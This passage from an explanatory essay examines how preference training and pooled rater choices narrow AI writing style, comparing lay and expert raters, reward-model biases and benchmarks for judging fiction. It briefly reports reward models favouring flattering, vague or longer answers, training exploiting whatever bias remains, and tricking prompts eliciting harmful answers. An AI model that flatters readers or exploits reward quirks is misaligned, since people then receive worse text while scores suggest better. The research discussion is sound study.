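Training therefore multiplies the odds of style A by exp((r_A − r_B) / β), so a small β allows large changes. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the general result for any number of texts, in which each text's new probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(score / β). A style that the original model never uses keeps a probability of zero, however high its score.

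### Two styles and a mixed panel

Suppose a model uses two styles, A and B, equally often. Lay readers choose A 57.4 per cent of the time and experts choose it 26.5 per cent of the time, the same rates at which they chose prompted AI prose in the 2025 test. The developers set β to 0.1 and pool all the choices without recording who made them.

| Share of choices made by experts | Pooled share choosing A | Lead of A in score | Trained model's use of A |
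|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 0.30 | 95% |
| 10% | 54.3% | 0.17 | 85% |
| 24% | 50.0% | 0.00 | 50% |
| 50% | 42.0% | −0.32 | 4% |
| All | 26.5% | −1.02 | under 0.01% |

Small majorities grow because dividing the score by a β of 0.1 raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. Lay readers favour A by 1.35 to 1, and the trained model favours it by nearly 20 to 1. With β at 1, the model would use A 57.4 per cent of the time, as often as lay readers choose it. With no penalty, it would always use A. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) make this point with a split of 51 to 49 in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*: a model that simply maximises the score drops the minority's choice altogether. This can happen even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly.

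The table also shows that averaging hides a minority's strong view. Experts reject A by almost three to one, but when they make a tenth of the choices, they lower the pooled share by only three points. Even if they never chose A, the pooled share would be 51.7 per cent and the trained model would still use A about 66 per cent of the time. A single group with a mild preference could also produce a share of 54.3 per cent, and the reward model cannot distinguish the two cases.

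Near the tipping point, the model's use of A depends heavily on the make-up of the panel and on chance. Raising the experts' share of the choices from 20 to 30 per cent cuts the model's use of A from 62 to 32 per cent. If the true pooled share is 52 per cent and the developers collect 1,000 choices, they will usually observe a share between about 49 and 55 per cent, and the trained model could use A anywhere from 39 to 89 per cent of the time.

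The example simplifies a lot. It assumes that the reward model learns the raters' shares exactly and that training reaches the optimum, though developers may stop early. It also treats each style as one text, while a real reward model scores every text separately and may score some passages higher than others in the same style. The value of β is only illustrative.

The least realistic assumption is that the model starts out using both styles equally often, since a model that already writes typical AI prose will seldom use any other style. If the original model used style A 99 per cent of the time, an even mix of lay and expert choices would reduce that only to about 79 per cent. When the style experts prefer starts out rare, outvoting lay readers may not be enough to make it the model's usual style.

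Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards the model for varying its output. In theory, the model would then favour each response in the same proportion as the raters do. When they tried a version of this on two small language models, their measure of mismatch fell by 29 and 41 per cent.

### A hidden vote among three texts

With more than two texts, pooled choices can also favour a text that most raters would vote against. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks texts by Borda count when the training data leave out something that affects raters' choices, such as which group they belong to. Borda count is a voting rule that orders candidates by their average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes an unlimited number of choices, with raters comparing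 every pair equally often.

When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each text's total predicted wins equal its actual wins. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the text with the best average record must get the highest score.

Suppose 60 lay readers and 40 experts rank a smooth, a plain and a strange version of the same scene. The lay readers like the smooth version best, then the plain, then the strange. The experts like the plain version best, then the strange, then the smooth.

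| Version | Beats smooth | Beats plain | Beats strange | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Plain | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Strange | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model scores the plain version highest, although 60 per cent of the raters prefer the smooth one to either alternative. If the raters hadn't seen the strange version, the smooth one would have beaten the plain one by 60 to 40. Which drafts the developers show can therefore determine which style the model learns, even if every rater's taste stays the same.

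Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also gain by lying. If the lay readers pretended to prefer the strange version to the plain one, the plain version's average would fall to 40 per cent and the smooth one would win. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but people who vote on a public site because they care about the result might.

Borda count also doesn't measure how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for poor students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grants less, even though a few users badly need the information. For prose, suppose nine readers in ten like a style slightly and gain one point of enjoyment from it, while the tenth finds it unbearable and loses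 20. Average enjoyment falls by 1.1 points, but the style wins 90 per cent of its comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average enjoyment from comparisons alone. They see some benefit in this, since a system that gave full weight to extreme preferences could let a few people dominate.

Random errors alone do much less harm than differences in standards between groups of raters, which can change what the model learns. If the errors affect every text in the same way, the reward model still ranks the texts by average enjoyment, though careless raters make training less efficient.

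Siththaranjan and colleagues used chatbot answers to test the effect of pooling choices made by different standards. Anthropic had asked raters to judge some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness choices scored a harmful answer higher for 3.7 per cent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. One trained only on the helpfulness choices did so for 52.4 per cent, and one trained on both for 25.1 per cent. This is good evidence that the mix of standards caused the difference, because the researchers trained all three models in the same way on different choices.

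They also trained reward models that estimate a range of scores for each answer. Differences between answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in these scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the two combined. Hidden disagreement can therefore be detected in pooled data. The same check could show that a set of choices about prose mixes different standards, but it could not identify which choices came from experts.

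### Familiar text and longer text

Raters who disagree about much else may still share some biases, and pooling their ratings strengthens those biases. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to choose typical text. They measured how typical an answer was by how easily a base model (one trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant) could predict it. In HelpSteer, a public collection of rated chatbot answers, they found 6,874 pairs in which human raters had judged both answers equally correct. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful, which means it got the higher rating about 59 per cent of the time.

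Zhang and colleagues add this bias to the β formula. If α is the weight raters give to typicality, the formula raises each text's original probability to the power γ = 1 + α/β before accounting for quality. If the original model writes three equally good endings to a story 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time, then with γ at 3 the trained model writes them 78, 17 and 5 per cent of the time. Typicality works as a tie-breaker, so it should matter most in tasks such as fiction, where many different answers are equally good.

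The published estimate doesn't show how strong this effect is in practice. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 to 0.65 from the average predictability of each token (a word or word fragment), but their formula uses the probability of the whole text. For a 300-token answer, 0.57 must be divided by 300, which gives about 0.002. With β at 0.1, γ is then about 1.02, whereas using 0.57 directly would give 6.7.

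The evidence for this bias is also correlational. Clear answers are often predictable, so raters may have been rewarding clarity rather than typicality. Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in four other collections, where the preferred answer was the more typical one in 54 to 62 per cent of pairs. But GPT-4 made the choices in one of these and helped make them in another, and none of the collections consists of fiction.

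The evidence on length includes fiction. When Fein and colleagues built LitBench from Reddit votes, the more popular story in a pair was the longer one 65 per cent of the time. They then trained one reward model on these pairs and another on a set in which longer and shorter stories won equally often. The first model strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. The unbalanced pairs therefore caused the model's bias, but they don't show that Reddit users like length for its own sake, because people who write longer stories may also put more work into them.

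Length matters less in some other preference datasets. In the one that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Correcting for length can do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which two correction methods lowered a reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on requests that needed a long answer. It also argues that when developers remove one bias, training tends to exploit another.

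A reward model can also score answers higher for features that people don't prefer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, fuller of jargon or more like a list, while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. On average, people's choices correlated weakly and negatively with the exaggerated feature (−0.12), while a reward model's choices correlated positively with it (+0.36).

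The reward models may have learned this from small imbalances in their training data. When only one of two answers used jargon, that answer won 54.4 per cent of the time. A reward model that learned exactly this figure and nothing else would score the version with jargon slightly higher every time. After Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the exaggerated version lost, the reward models still disagreed with the human majority in 32.5 per cent of cases, down from 39.4 per cent.

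Comparisons of single answers also don't measure the harm done by repetition. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, counted the phrase "rather than" in papers on language technology. It appeared 0.13 times per 1,000 words in 2019 and 0.99 times in 2026. Two of the researchers, who didn't know which year a sentence came from, were annoyed by almost none of the 2019 uses and about one in ten of the 2026 uses.

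A 7,000-word paper now contains the phrase about seven times. If each use has a one-in-ten chance of annoying a reader, about half of all papers will annoy that reader at least once, which matches what Zamaraeva and colleagues found. They also report that preference data and open reward models favour the phrase. They suspect that preference training spread it, because a rater who sees it once in a short answer may think it precise and never has to read it seven times. They didn't test this by training a model with and without the suspected cause. The same reasoning applies to any device that readers like once but tire of when it is repeated, such as a neat closing line.

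### Where variety disappears

Much of the loss of variety happens before preference training begins. Developers first train a base model on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The open models in the table below then went through direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training that uses the β formula without a separate reward model. At each stage, researchers generated many answers to the same request and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

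| Model and task | Variety left after example answers | Variety left after preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (70B), poems | 46% | 24% |
| Olmo 3 Think (7B), average of 15 tasks | 38% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (7B), average of 15 tasks | 62% | 39% |

(The base model's variety counts as 100 per cent.)

The Tülu figures come from Zhang and colleagues, and the Olmo figures from Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. The two Olmo versions went through the same kinds of training on different data. Think learned from the answers of only two other models and lost most of its variety at the first stage. Instruct learned from a wider range of sources and lost more during preference training. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct started from a partly trained Think model.

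In short stories, the narrowing came with an apparent gain in quality. In 16 attempts at the same prompt, the base model produced the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories, and the fully trained models about 2.6. An AI judge preferred the trained models' stories more than 97 per cent of the time. A reader who saw only one of the 16 would notice the improvement but could not tell how similar the stories were. In the Think version, the vocabulary became more varied while the meanings grew more alike, so the stories were much the same but in different words.

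Crowd taste can't have caused these losses directly. Tülu 3's preference data came from GPT-4-class AI judges. Olmo 3's came largely from pairs of answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and from pairs that GPT judged. Those models may have learned crowd taste in their own training, but nobody has measured how much they passed on.

The training method can also narrow a model's output when the texts are equally good. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how models settle on a few answers even when others would earn the same reward. Reinforcement learning strengthens the answers a model happens to produce, so those that come up more often are strengthened more often. The β penalty counteracts this. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), variety kept falling without the penalty, but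 some survived with it. Those experiments used planning problems, which didn't involve readers' taste.

Training also seems to pull fiction towards one kind of writing. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, gave four versions of a 32B OLMo model the openings of human stories and compared their continuations with the originals. For stories from *The New Yorker*, variation in style between the base model's continuations was six times the human level. It fell to 0.84 times the human level after training on example answers and 0.49 times after preference training. Sentences expressing conflict made up about 47 per cent of the base model's text, 20 per cent of the human text and 7.5 per cent of the final model's.

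The final model continued stories from *The New Yorker* and from a free self-publishing site in almost the same style, closer to ordinary online fiction than to the magazine's. Lay taste could have caused this by shaping the training, but so could example answers written mostly in plain, practical prose. Li and colleagues list both among the possible causes and say their design can't separate them. They didn't ask readers whether the continuations felt flat.

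The most striking example of sameness comes from *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026), which collected 20,000 stories from four current models, among them Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-Mini, using prompts such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3 per cent of the stories. Half included a lighthouse. The name Elias was about 900 times as common as in published novels.

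Hamilton and Mimno then searched the training data of OLMo 3, the only one of the four models with public data. The words appeared in 3.0 per cent of the stories among the example answers, 8.0 per cent of the preferred stories in the preference data and 10.9 per cent of those used for later reinforcement learning. The rise is consistent with even a mild preference for such stories. With β at 0.1, a 63 per cent preference would be enough to take a kind of story from 4 to 88 per cent of a model's output. But this is a correlation in one model's data, and Hamilton and Mimno suggest another explanation. Many of the other training stories contained adult content or copyrighted characters, so a model that learns to avoid both may fall back on harmless stories about lighthouses.

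Originality appears to fall as well. Marco and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which the Creativity Index dropped by about 30 per cent after preference training. The index is lower when more of a text can be pieced together from snippets found on the web. Comparing models before and after training shows that something in the process reduced the score, but not how much of the drop came from the raters' taste and how much from the training method.

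Prompting can recover some of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers at once, each with an estimate of its probability. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one at a time. With Tülu 3, it recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that prompting can't solve the problem, but they tested a very different change, which was to stop the model from reasoning before it answered.

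Researchers could isolate the effect of crowd taste by having lay readers and experts judge the same pairs of stories, then training one copy of a model on each group's choices. Any difference in the variety of the copies' writing would come from the raters, because everything else would be the same.

### Who makes the choices

Early preference training relied on contractors. About 40 of them wrote example answers and ranked the model's output for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022. Anthropic used crowd workers for a similar project that year. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23 per cent between raters in OpenAI's project and 37 per cent between raters and researchers in Anthropic's. Both rates are lower than the roughly 46 per cent among general readers in the 2025 prose test. The comparison is loose, because the raters were mostly judging whether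 an answer was helpful, truthful or harmless, and people may agree on that more easily than on good prose.

AI judges have since replaced people in much of the public preference data. According to Zamaraeva and colleagues, GPT-4-class models judged the responses in two widely used collections, UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 mixture, while human raters judged those in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Training on the first two teaches a model to match another model's judgments, including any biases in them.

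Public voting sites collect choices from anyone who visits. On LMArena, the best known, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The French government runs a similar site to gather requests and votes in French. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French site, warns that an answer's style can sway votes and that people may think better of an answer because it arrives faster. It also cites evidence that the beginning of an answer has too much influence. This would be a serious problem for fiction, where the quality of an ending depends on everything before it.

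In 2024, LMArena introduced a style correction that adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for differences in length and in formatting such as headings, lists and bold type. LMArena estimates how much each affects the votes and ranks the models with those effects removed. The correction changes the ranking but not the votes, so a developer who trains on the raw votes still trains on the bias from length and formatting. It also has no term for clichés or narrative voice, which matter more in fiction than headings do.

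Reddit votes are closer to literary judgments, because people cast them on stories they chose to read. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs in LitBench and found that the winners often had a twist or a good joke. Some losers seemed dry, and others had confusing plots or strange diction. A reward model trained on such votes could learn to score unusual language lower, whether it was clumsy or deliberate.

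Hiring professional writers as raters would change little if their choices were pooled with a much larger number from crowd raters. In the two-style example, if experts made one choice in 20, the model's use of style A would fall only from 95 to 91 per cent. The experts' judgments would count for more if the developers recorded who made each choice and gave the experts' choices extra weight, or trained a separate reward model on them.

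## Can models be trained on expert taste instead?

Models can be trained on expert taste to some extent. One small reward model learned from about 1,000 AI passages and trained writers' edits of them. In 73 per cent of test pairs, it correctly predicted which version of a passage professional writers preferred. Other writers also ranked the revisions it selected above the original AI drafts, on average. But selecting a good draft is easier than training a model to write one, and several recent attempts at such training use other AI models for their "expert" judgments.

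### Learning from Reddit votes

Whose literary taste a reward model learns matters only if it can learn literary taste at all. LitBench tests this with stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories written to shared prompts and readers vote for the ones they like. Fein and colleagues trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories from before 2023, then had them pick the story with more votes in 2,480 newer pairs.

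| Judge | Picked the story with more votes |
|---|---|
| Best trained reward model | 78% |
| Best trained reward model that explains its choice first | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 58% |

The votes therefore follow patterns that a model can learn and apply to new stories. Those patterns are harder to identify, because voters didn't have to read both stories and compare them, and a story's vote count depends on how many people opened it as well as what share of them liked it. If 1,000 people open one story and 5 per cent vote for it, it gets 50 votes. If 200 people open a better-liked story and 20 per cent vote for it, it gets only 40.

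Fein and colleagues corrected for some of this. They used only stories with at least ten votes, dropped pairs with similar vote totals, and kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later and so had less time to collect votes. These checks mattered more than the amount of data. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the check on posting time reached only about 65 per cent.

The votes still contain some noise. The narrowest wins are around 14 votes to 10, and 24 people voting at random between two stories would produce a gap at least that wide more than half the time. Votes can also reflect the author's reputation or social dynamics on the forum. In the 2025 version of the paper, Fein and colleagues add that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, so the benchmark reflects that group's consensus.

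To find out what winning stories had in common, Fein and colleagues reduced the differences between stories to 32 features and had an AI model describe them. Winners more often included a character's self-reflection, witty dialogue or jokes about storytelling, while losers more often stopped to explain an invented world. A simple model that used only these features predicted the winner 61 per cent of the time, which leaves much of what the best reward model learned unexplained.

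They also tested the reward model on AI fiction. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst of each set. Between 10 and 13 crowd raters then compared each pair, and they preferred the story the reward model had picked as best 56.4 per cent of the time.

The drop from 78 to 56 per cent is less serious than it looks, because the first figure is based on the total votes of many readers and the second on individual choices. General readers in the 2025 test by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon split about 64 to 36 on a typical pair. If the crowd raters were similarly divided, a model that always picked the majority's favourite would match only 64 per cent of their choices. On that assumption, the reward model's 56.4 per cent implies that it picked the more popular story in about 73 per cent of pairs. This estimate is rough because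 there were only 40 pairs, and the task should have been easy because it compared the best of 64 stories with the worst.

### Pairs without obvious errors

Reward models may do well on ordinary preference data by spotting mistakes. To remove that shortcut, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (*Beyond Correctness*, 2026) built WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of AI texts in English and Chinese. They screened out texts with serious grammatical or factual errors and tried to match the rest for length. The genres range from poetry and fiction to advertising copy.

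Eleven annotators scored the texts from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. They came through a professional annotation service and had eight hours of training, but the paper doesn't report any professional standing in literature, so they count as quasi-experts. Only four scored the English texts. A pair of texts entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed which was better and the scores differed by at least one point.

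Four standard reward models, which read a text and output a score, picked the preferred text in 52.7 per cent of cases on average. Ying and colleagues call this indistinguishable from chance, but one of the models reached 62.6 per cent on the 1,200 English pairs, far more than chance could explain.

The table of results also contains a probable copying error. Two of the four models have identical English scores in all eight genres, although one has 7 billion parameters and was built to judge mathematics, and the other has 27 billion. Without the maths model and the other model's suspect English score, the average rises only to 54.9 per cent, so the main finding that standard reward models are poor at telling competent prose from better prose still holds.

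The paired texts seem to have been only loosely matched for length. Among the English texts, the standard deviation of length is three times as large for the preferred texts as for the rejected ones, which couldn't happen if the texts in each pair were nearly equal in length.

The paper's most striking claim is that reward models which reason in words before choosing reach 81.8 per cent. That is the English score of one model out of three:

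| Reward model that reasons first | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |

The six scores average about 65 per cent, which is still better than the standard models. But among 14 general-purpose language models used as judges without special training, those that reasoned first did no better than the others. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1 per cent in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, which doesn't reason first, scored 68.7 per cent.

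### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning lowered judges' accuracy in LitBench and appeared to raise it in WritingPreferenceBench, perhaps because the two datasets were labeled differently. WritingPreferenceBench's annotators followed written standards for each genre, which a model can apply step by step when it reasons in words. LitBench's labels came from Reddit voters, who had no such standards, so reasoning about their votes may produce a plausible explanation that leads the model to the wrong answer.

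*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* supports the idea that written criteria miss part of a shared taste. It compares reward models trained on whole texts with models given only each text's scores on criteria written by an AI. It estimates that such criteria capture at least 85 per cent of the predictable preference in fields such as law and mathematics, but only 61 to 85 per cent in creative writing, humour and peer review. Across fields, the criteria captured least when the judgments came from community votes and most when editors or juries had made the selection, so an expert's taste may be easier to put into words than a crowd's.

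But the labels can't be the whole explanation, because reasoning helped in a later experiment that used labels derived from the same Reddit votes. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a large judge on LitBench that agreed with the votes 79 per cent of the time, and used its verdicts to train smaller judges. A judge with 4 billion parameters reached 64.7 per cent accuracy when it learned by copying a larger model's reasoning, and 83.2 per cent when it wrote its own reasoning and was rewarded for each correct verdict.

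This suggests that the training method matters a great deal. Fein and colleagues had used the copying method, with explanations from GPT-4.1. The comparison isn't exact, because the smaller judges had to predict another AI model's verdicts instead of the votes, and those verdicts may be more regular.

In the same experiment, Raychev and colleagues used their small judges to train language models to write stories. More accurate judges did not always produce better writers, which complicates training on expert taste. The judges that reasoned were more accurate, but those that answered without reasoning produced the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons. In another run, a judge with 79.2 per cent accuracy trained a better writer than a later version of the same judge with 82.3 per cent.

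The large judge that compared the writers also answered without reasoning, so it may have favoured writers trained by similar judges. A different AI judge preferred those writers in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is compatible with no difference. No human rated the stories. Still, a judge that does well on human stories can do badly on the stories a model starts to write during training. Developers who train a judge on expert choices would therefore need experts to read what the language model eventually writes, even if the judge passed every earlier test.

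### Learning from editors' changes

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) provides the best evidence that a reward model can learn from trained writers. It uses LAMP, an existing collection of 1,282 AI-written passages of 150 to 400 words, each paired with an edited version. Editors from graduate writing programmes fixed clichés, needless explanation and clumsy phrases, making about eight changes per passage. Each passage has a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing.

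A reward model can learn more precisely what an expert dislikes from an edited pair than from a choice between two unrelated stories, because the subject and events stay almost the same and the score has to depend on the wording. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a reward model on 1,000 edited passages. When they later applied the editors' changes to test passages one at a time, each change raised the median score by 0.2 points, although the training data included no half-edited passages.

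They then tested it on five collections of pairs. Fein and colleagues later ran their own model, trained on Reddit votes, on the same collections. The table also shows the results of Pangram, the program that detects AI text:

| Pairs | Who decided which was better | Trained on edits | Trained on Reddit votes | AI detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* passages and AI imitations | Nobody: the human text counts as better | 99.8% | 50.2% | 100% |
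| Famous authors and writing students' imitations | Nobody: the famous author counts as better | 67.3% | 66.8% | 47.3% |
| *Art or Artifice* stories | Three experts | 80.6% | 47.2% | 72.6% |
| LAMP passages, unedited and edited | Three professional writers | 72.6% | 47.8% | 56.5% |
| Creative writing from LMArena | Site visitors | 51.0% | 53.8% | 48.4% |

The reward model trained on edits averages 74 per cent across the five, and the one trained on votes averages 53 per cent. The table does not show that the first learned expert taste and the second learned crowd taste. In the first two rows, no reader compared the texts. A model can score perfectly in the first row by recognising AI prose, as the detector did. In the second row, where people wrote both texts, the two reward models did equally well.

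The third row also partly tests whether a model can detect AI text. Each group in *Art or Artifice* had one *New Yorker* story and three AI stories, so half of the possible pairs include a human story (the paper says a quarter). Experts nearly always preferred the human story, so a model that recognised AI text and guessed on the remaining pairs would score about 75 per cent. If the reward model trained on edits was right on every pair that included a human story, it was right on about 61 per cent of the pairs with only AI stories. There were only 36 of those pairs, too few to rule out luck.

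That leaves the LAMP passages as the best evidence. The reward model did much better on them than the detector did, so it had learned more than how to recognise AI text. But it was trained on passages from the same collection, while the model trained on votes was trained only on human-written stories several hundred words long. Researchers would have to train two reward models on the same pairs, one with expert choices and one with crowd choices, to learn whether the raters or the texts caused the difference between the models.

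Chakrabarty and colleagues also put their reward model to practical use. They trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to edit as the LAMP editors had, and then:

1. had GPT-4o or Llama write 100 first drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy
2. generated 20 edited versions of each draft
3. discarded any version that the reward model scored below the draft
4. showed professional writers the draft, the highest-scoring version and a random one from the rest

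Nine writers with links to leading MFA programmes took part, and three of them ranked each set. The highest-scoring version had an average rank of 1.58, the random version 2.09 and the draft 2.26. Editing alone helped only a little, and most of the gain came from using the reward model to pick a version.

The writers agreed with the reward model in 66 per cent of comparisons, and in 72.2 per cent when its scores differed by more than a point. An individual writer agreed only about 55 per cent of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, and 80 per cent of the time when they differed by more than three points. A developer could therefore trust large differences and ignore small ones, though reinforcement learning will usually exploit small ones too.

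The last part of the paper is less convincing. The reward model had seen only AI passages and edits of them, so Chakrabarty and colleagues added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each with a score of 10, and 80 by published writing students, each with a score of 7.5. They assigned these scores without having anyone rate the paragraphs. The retrained model gave original passages by award-winning authors a median score of 8.9. Passages that language models wrote from short descriptions of those originals had medians of 4.8 to 6.6. The gap partly reflects the researchers' own assumption that published human prose deserves high scores, which the reward model had learned from the added paragraphs.

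### When the expert is an AI model

Expert judgments are slow and costly to collect, so several projects from 2026 use language models as the experts. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a small model learns to write 1,000-word stories from "expert supervision" provided by Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons about each story's merits and scores it out of 100. When it grades the same story repeatedly, its scores have a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points.

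*Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes a reward model for stories trained partly on human judgments but largely on those of models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. Several models voted on each pair, and the researchers kept only pairs with high agreement. This removes noise, but it also removes pairs where the choice depends on taste. The reward model therefore probably learns to judge easy pairs decisively without being trained on difficult ones.

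An AI judge has one practical advantage over a reward model. According to *POLARIS* (2026), a reward model can become outdated during training because the language model begins to produce stories unlike those the reward model learned from. A reward model also reduces quality to a single number. *POLARIS* instead uses a leading AI model to grade each new story against a detailed rubric, with a separate score and supporting evidence for each quality. The rubric can include criteria that writers suggest, but the AI model still decides what counts as a good metaphor.

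General-purpose AI judges don't seem well suited to that decision. *StoryAlign* (2026) reports that existing reward models and AI judges predict preferences between stories poorly and do best on fluency. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of small models through the usual stages of training. The models' own stories became more predictable. As judges, the models barely moved towards preferring predictable stories, but they became more sensitive to a story's length and to which story appeared first. A model trained with such a judge might therefore learn to write longer stories without writing better ones.

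### Professional writers as graders

Companies also use professional writers to evaluate finished models. Surge AI's *Hemingway-bench* leaderboard ranks language models by writers' blind comparisons of two answers to the same request. The requests include bedtime stories, business documents and text messages as well as fiction. Surge AI reports more than 5,000 comparisons. The judges came from its own platform and included screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and copy-editors.

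The results suggest that such writers see little difference between the leading models. In a version of the leaderboard that doesn't include Gemini 4 or GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 leads with a rating of 1118, followed by Gemini 3.6 Flash with 1075. If the ratings follow the usual Elo scale, which converts rating gaps into chances of winning, writers would prefer Claude Fable 5 to Gemini 3.6 Flash about 56 per cent of the time, and the second-placed model to the tenth only 54 per cent of the time. They would see a clear difference between the top and bottom of the list, preferring Claude Fable 5 to Amazon's Nova 2 Pro about 89 per cent of the time.

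Surge AI also argues that automatic grading fails for creative writing. On another leaderboard, EQ-Bench, a version of Claude scores the texts, and Surge reports that these scores agreed with expert writers as little as 43 per cent of the time. When asked for a story in the style of Rita Mae Brown, one model used four metaphors in its first five sentences. The writers unanimously preferred a plainer story by Gemini 3 Flash, but the automatic grader preferred the first story and rated it better at avoiding clichés.

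The example makes sense, since a grader that favours literary devices will reward a writer for adding more of them. But Surge sells human judgments and training data to AI companies, and advertises them on the leaderboard page. It therefore benefits if customers believe that automatic graders are unreliable and its own writers can be trusted. Surge also chose the examples, and "as little as 43 per cent" is presumably the lowest of several results. An independent panel of writers could check the claim by judging a random sample of the same pairs.

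### What each option costs

A developer who wants a model to write for expert readers has several options, which differ in price and in what the model can learn from them.

| Option | What the model can learn | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | Which of two whole texts is better | Fees for every comparison, and new labels as the model changes |
| Expert edits | Which phrases to change, and how | Little guidance on plot or originality |
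| Fine-tuning on good books | How particular authors write | Copyright, and the choice of books |
| A reward model for each group | How the groups' preferences differ | Enough data from every group |
| Letting users choose | What one reader likes | Very little data for each reader |

Having experts judge every AI-generated text would be prohibitively expensive, as Fein and colleagues say, but using expert judgments only to train a reward model would cost less. Experts in the 2025 test earned $7.50 per quality comparison. At that rate, one expert verdict on each of LitBench's 43,827 training pairs would cost about $330,000, and three verdicts on each would cost about $1 million. A large AI company could easily afford this, though a university group rarely could.

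Comparisons were cheaper in the experiment with edited drafts. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid the nine writers $100 for ranking ten sets of three passages. Each ranking gives three pairwise comparisons, so a comparison cost about $3.33.

Some expert judgments are already available. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* uses about 119,000 magazine picks, along with awards and book deals for fiction. These judgments reflect real decisions, but editors usually know who wrote a text and what else they have published that month.

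Results with 1,000 edited passages suggest that training on edits takes fewer passages. But an editor can make a dull story less clumsy without making it worth reading. Fine-tuning on an author's books needs no raters, and it changed how the experts judged AI passages in the 2025 test. Someone still has to decide what should happen in the story, though, and in that test the researchers supplied a detailed summary.

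To train separate reward models, developers would have to record who made each choice. Marco and colleagues found two clusters of readers that roughly matched expertise, so two reward models might capture much of the difference between experts and lay readers. But literature students fell into both clusters, so developers should sort readers by their choices as well as their qualifications.

Averaging two reward models gives nearly the same result as pooling the choices. In the earlier example of two styles, with the penalty weight β at 0.1, the trained model would use style A about 3 per cent of the time if the developers weighted the two groups' scores equally, and 4 per cent if they pooled equal numbers of choices from each group.

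Separate reward models would let developers apply the experts' scores to requests for literary fiction and patients' scores to medical leaflets. Developers could also reject any draft that either group dislikes, but both groups would first need to rate some of the same texts as acceptable or unacceptable. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so without those ratings a score of 2 from the experts' model doesn't mean the same thing as a score of 2 from the lay readers' model.

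Letting users choose avoids the question of whose taste should count, at least for stories that only one person will read. *PREFINE* (2025) describes a system that uses four of a reader's past judgments to simulate that reader as a critic and write a personal rubric. Four choices, each between two plots, can distinguish at most 16 kinds of reader. *LITERARYBIGFIVE* (2026) offers a more direct method, which describes an author's style along five dimensions that people can interpret. The dimensions come from ten classic books in English, so they may not cover much contemporary prose. Most people would probably leave such settings alone, so developers would still have to choose a default.

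### Separating standards from taste

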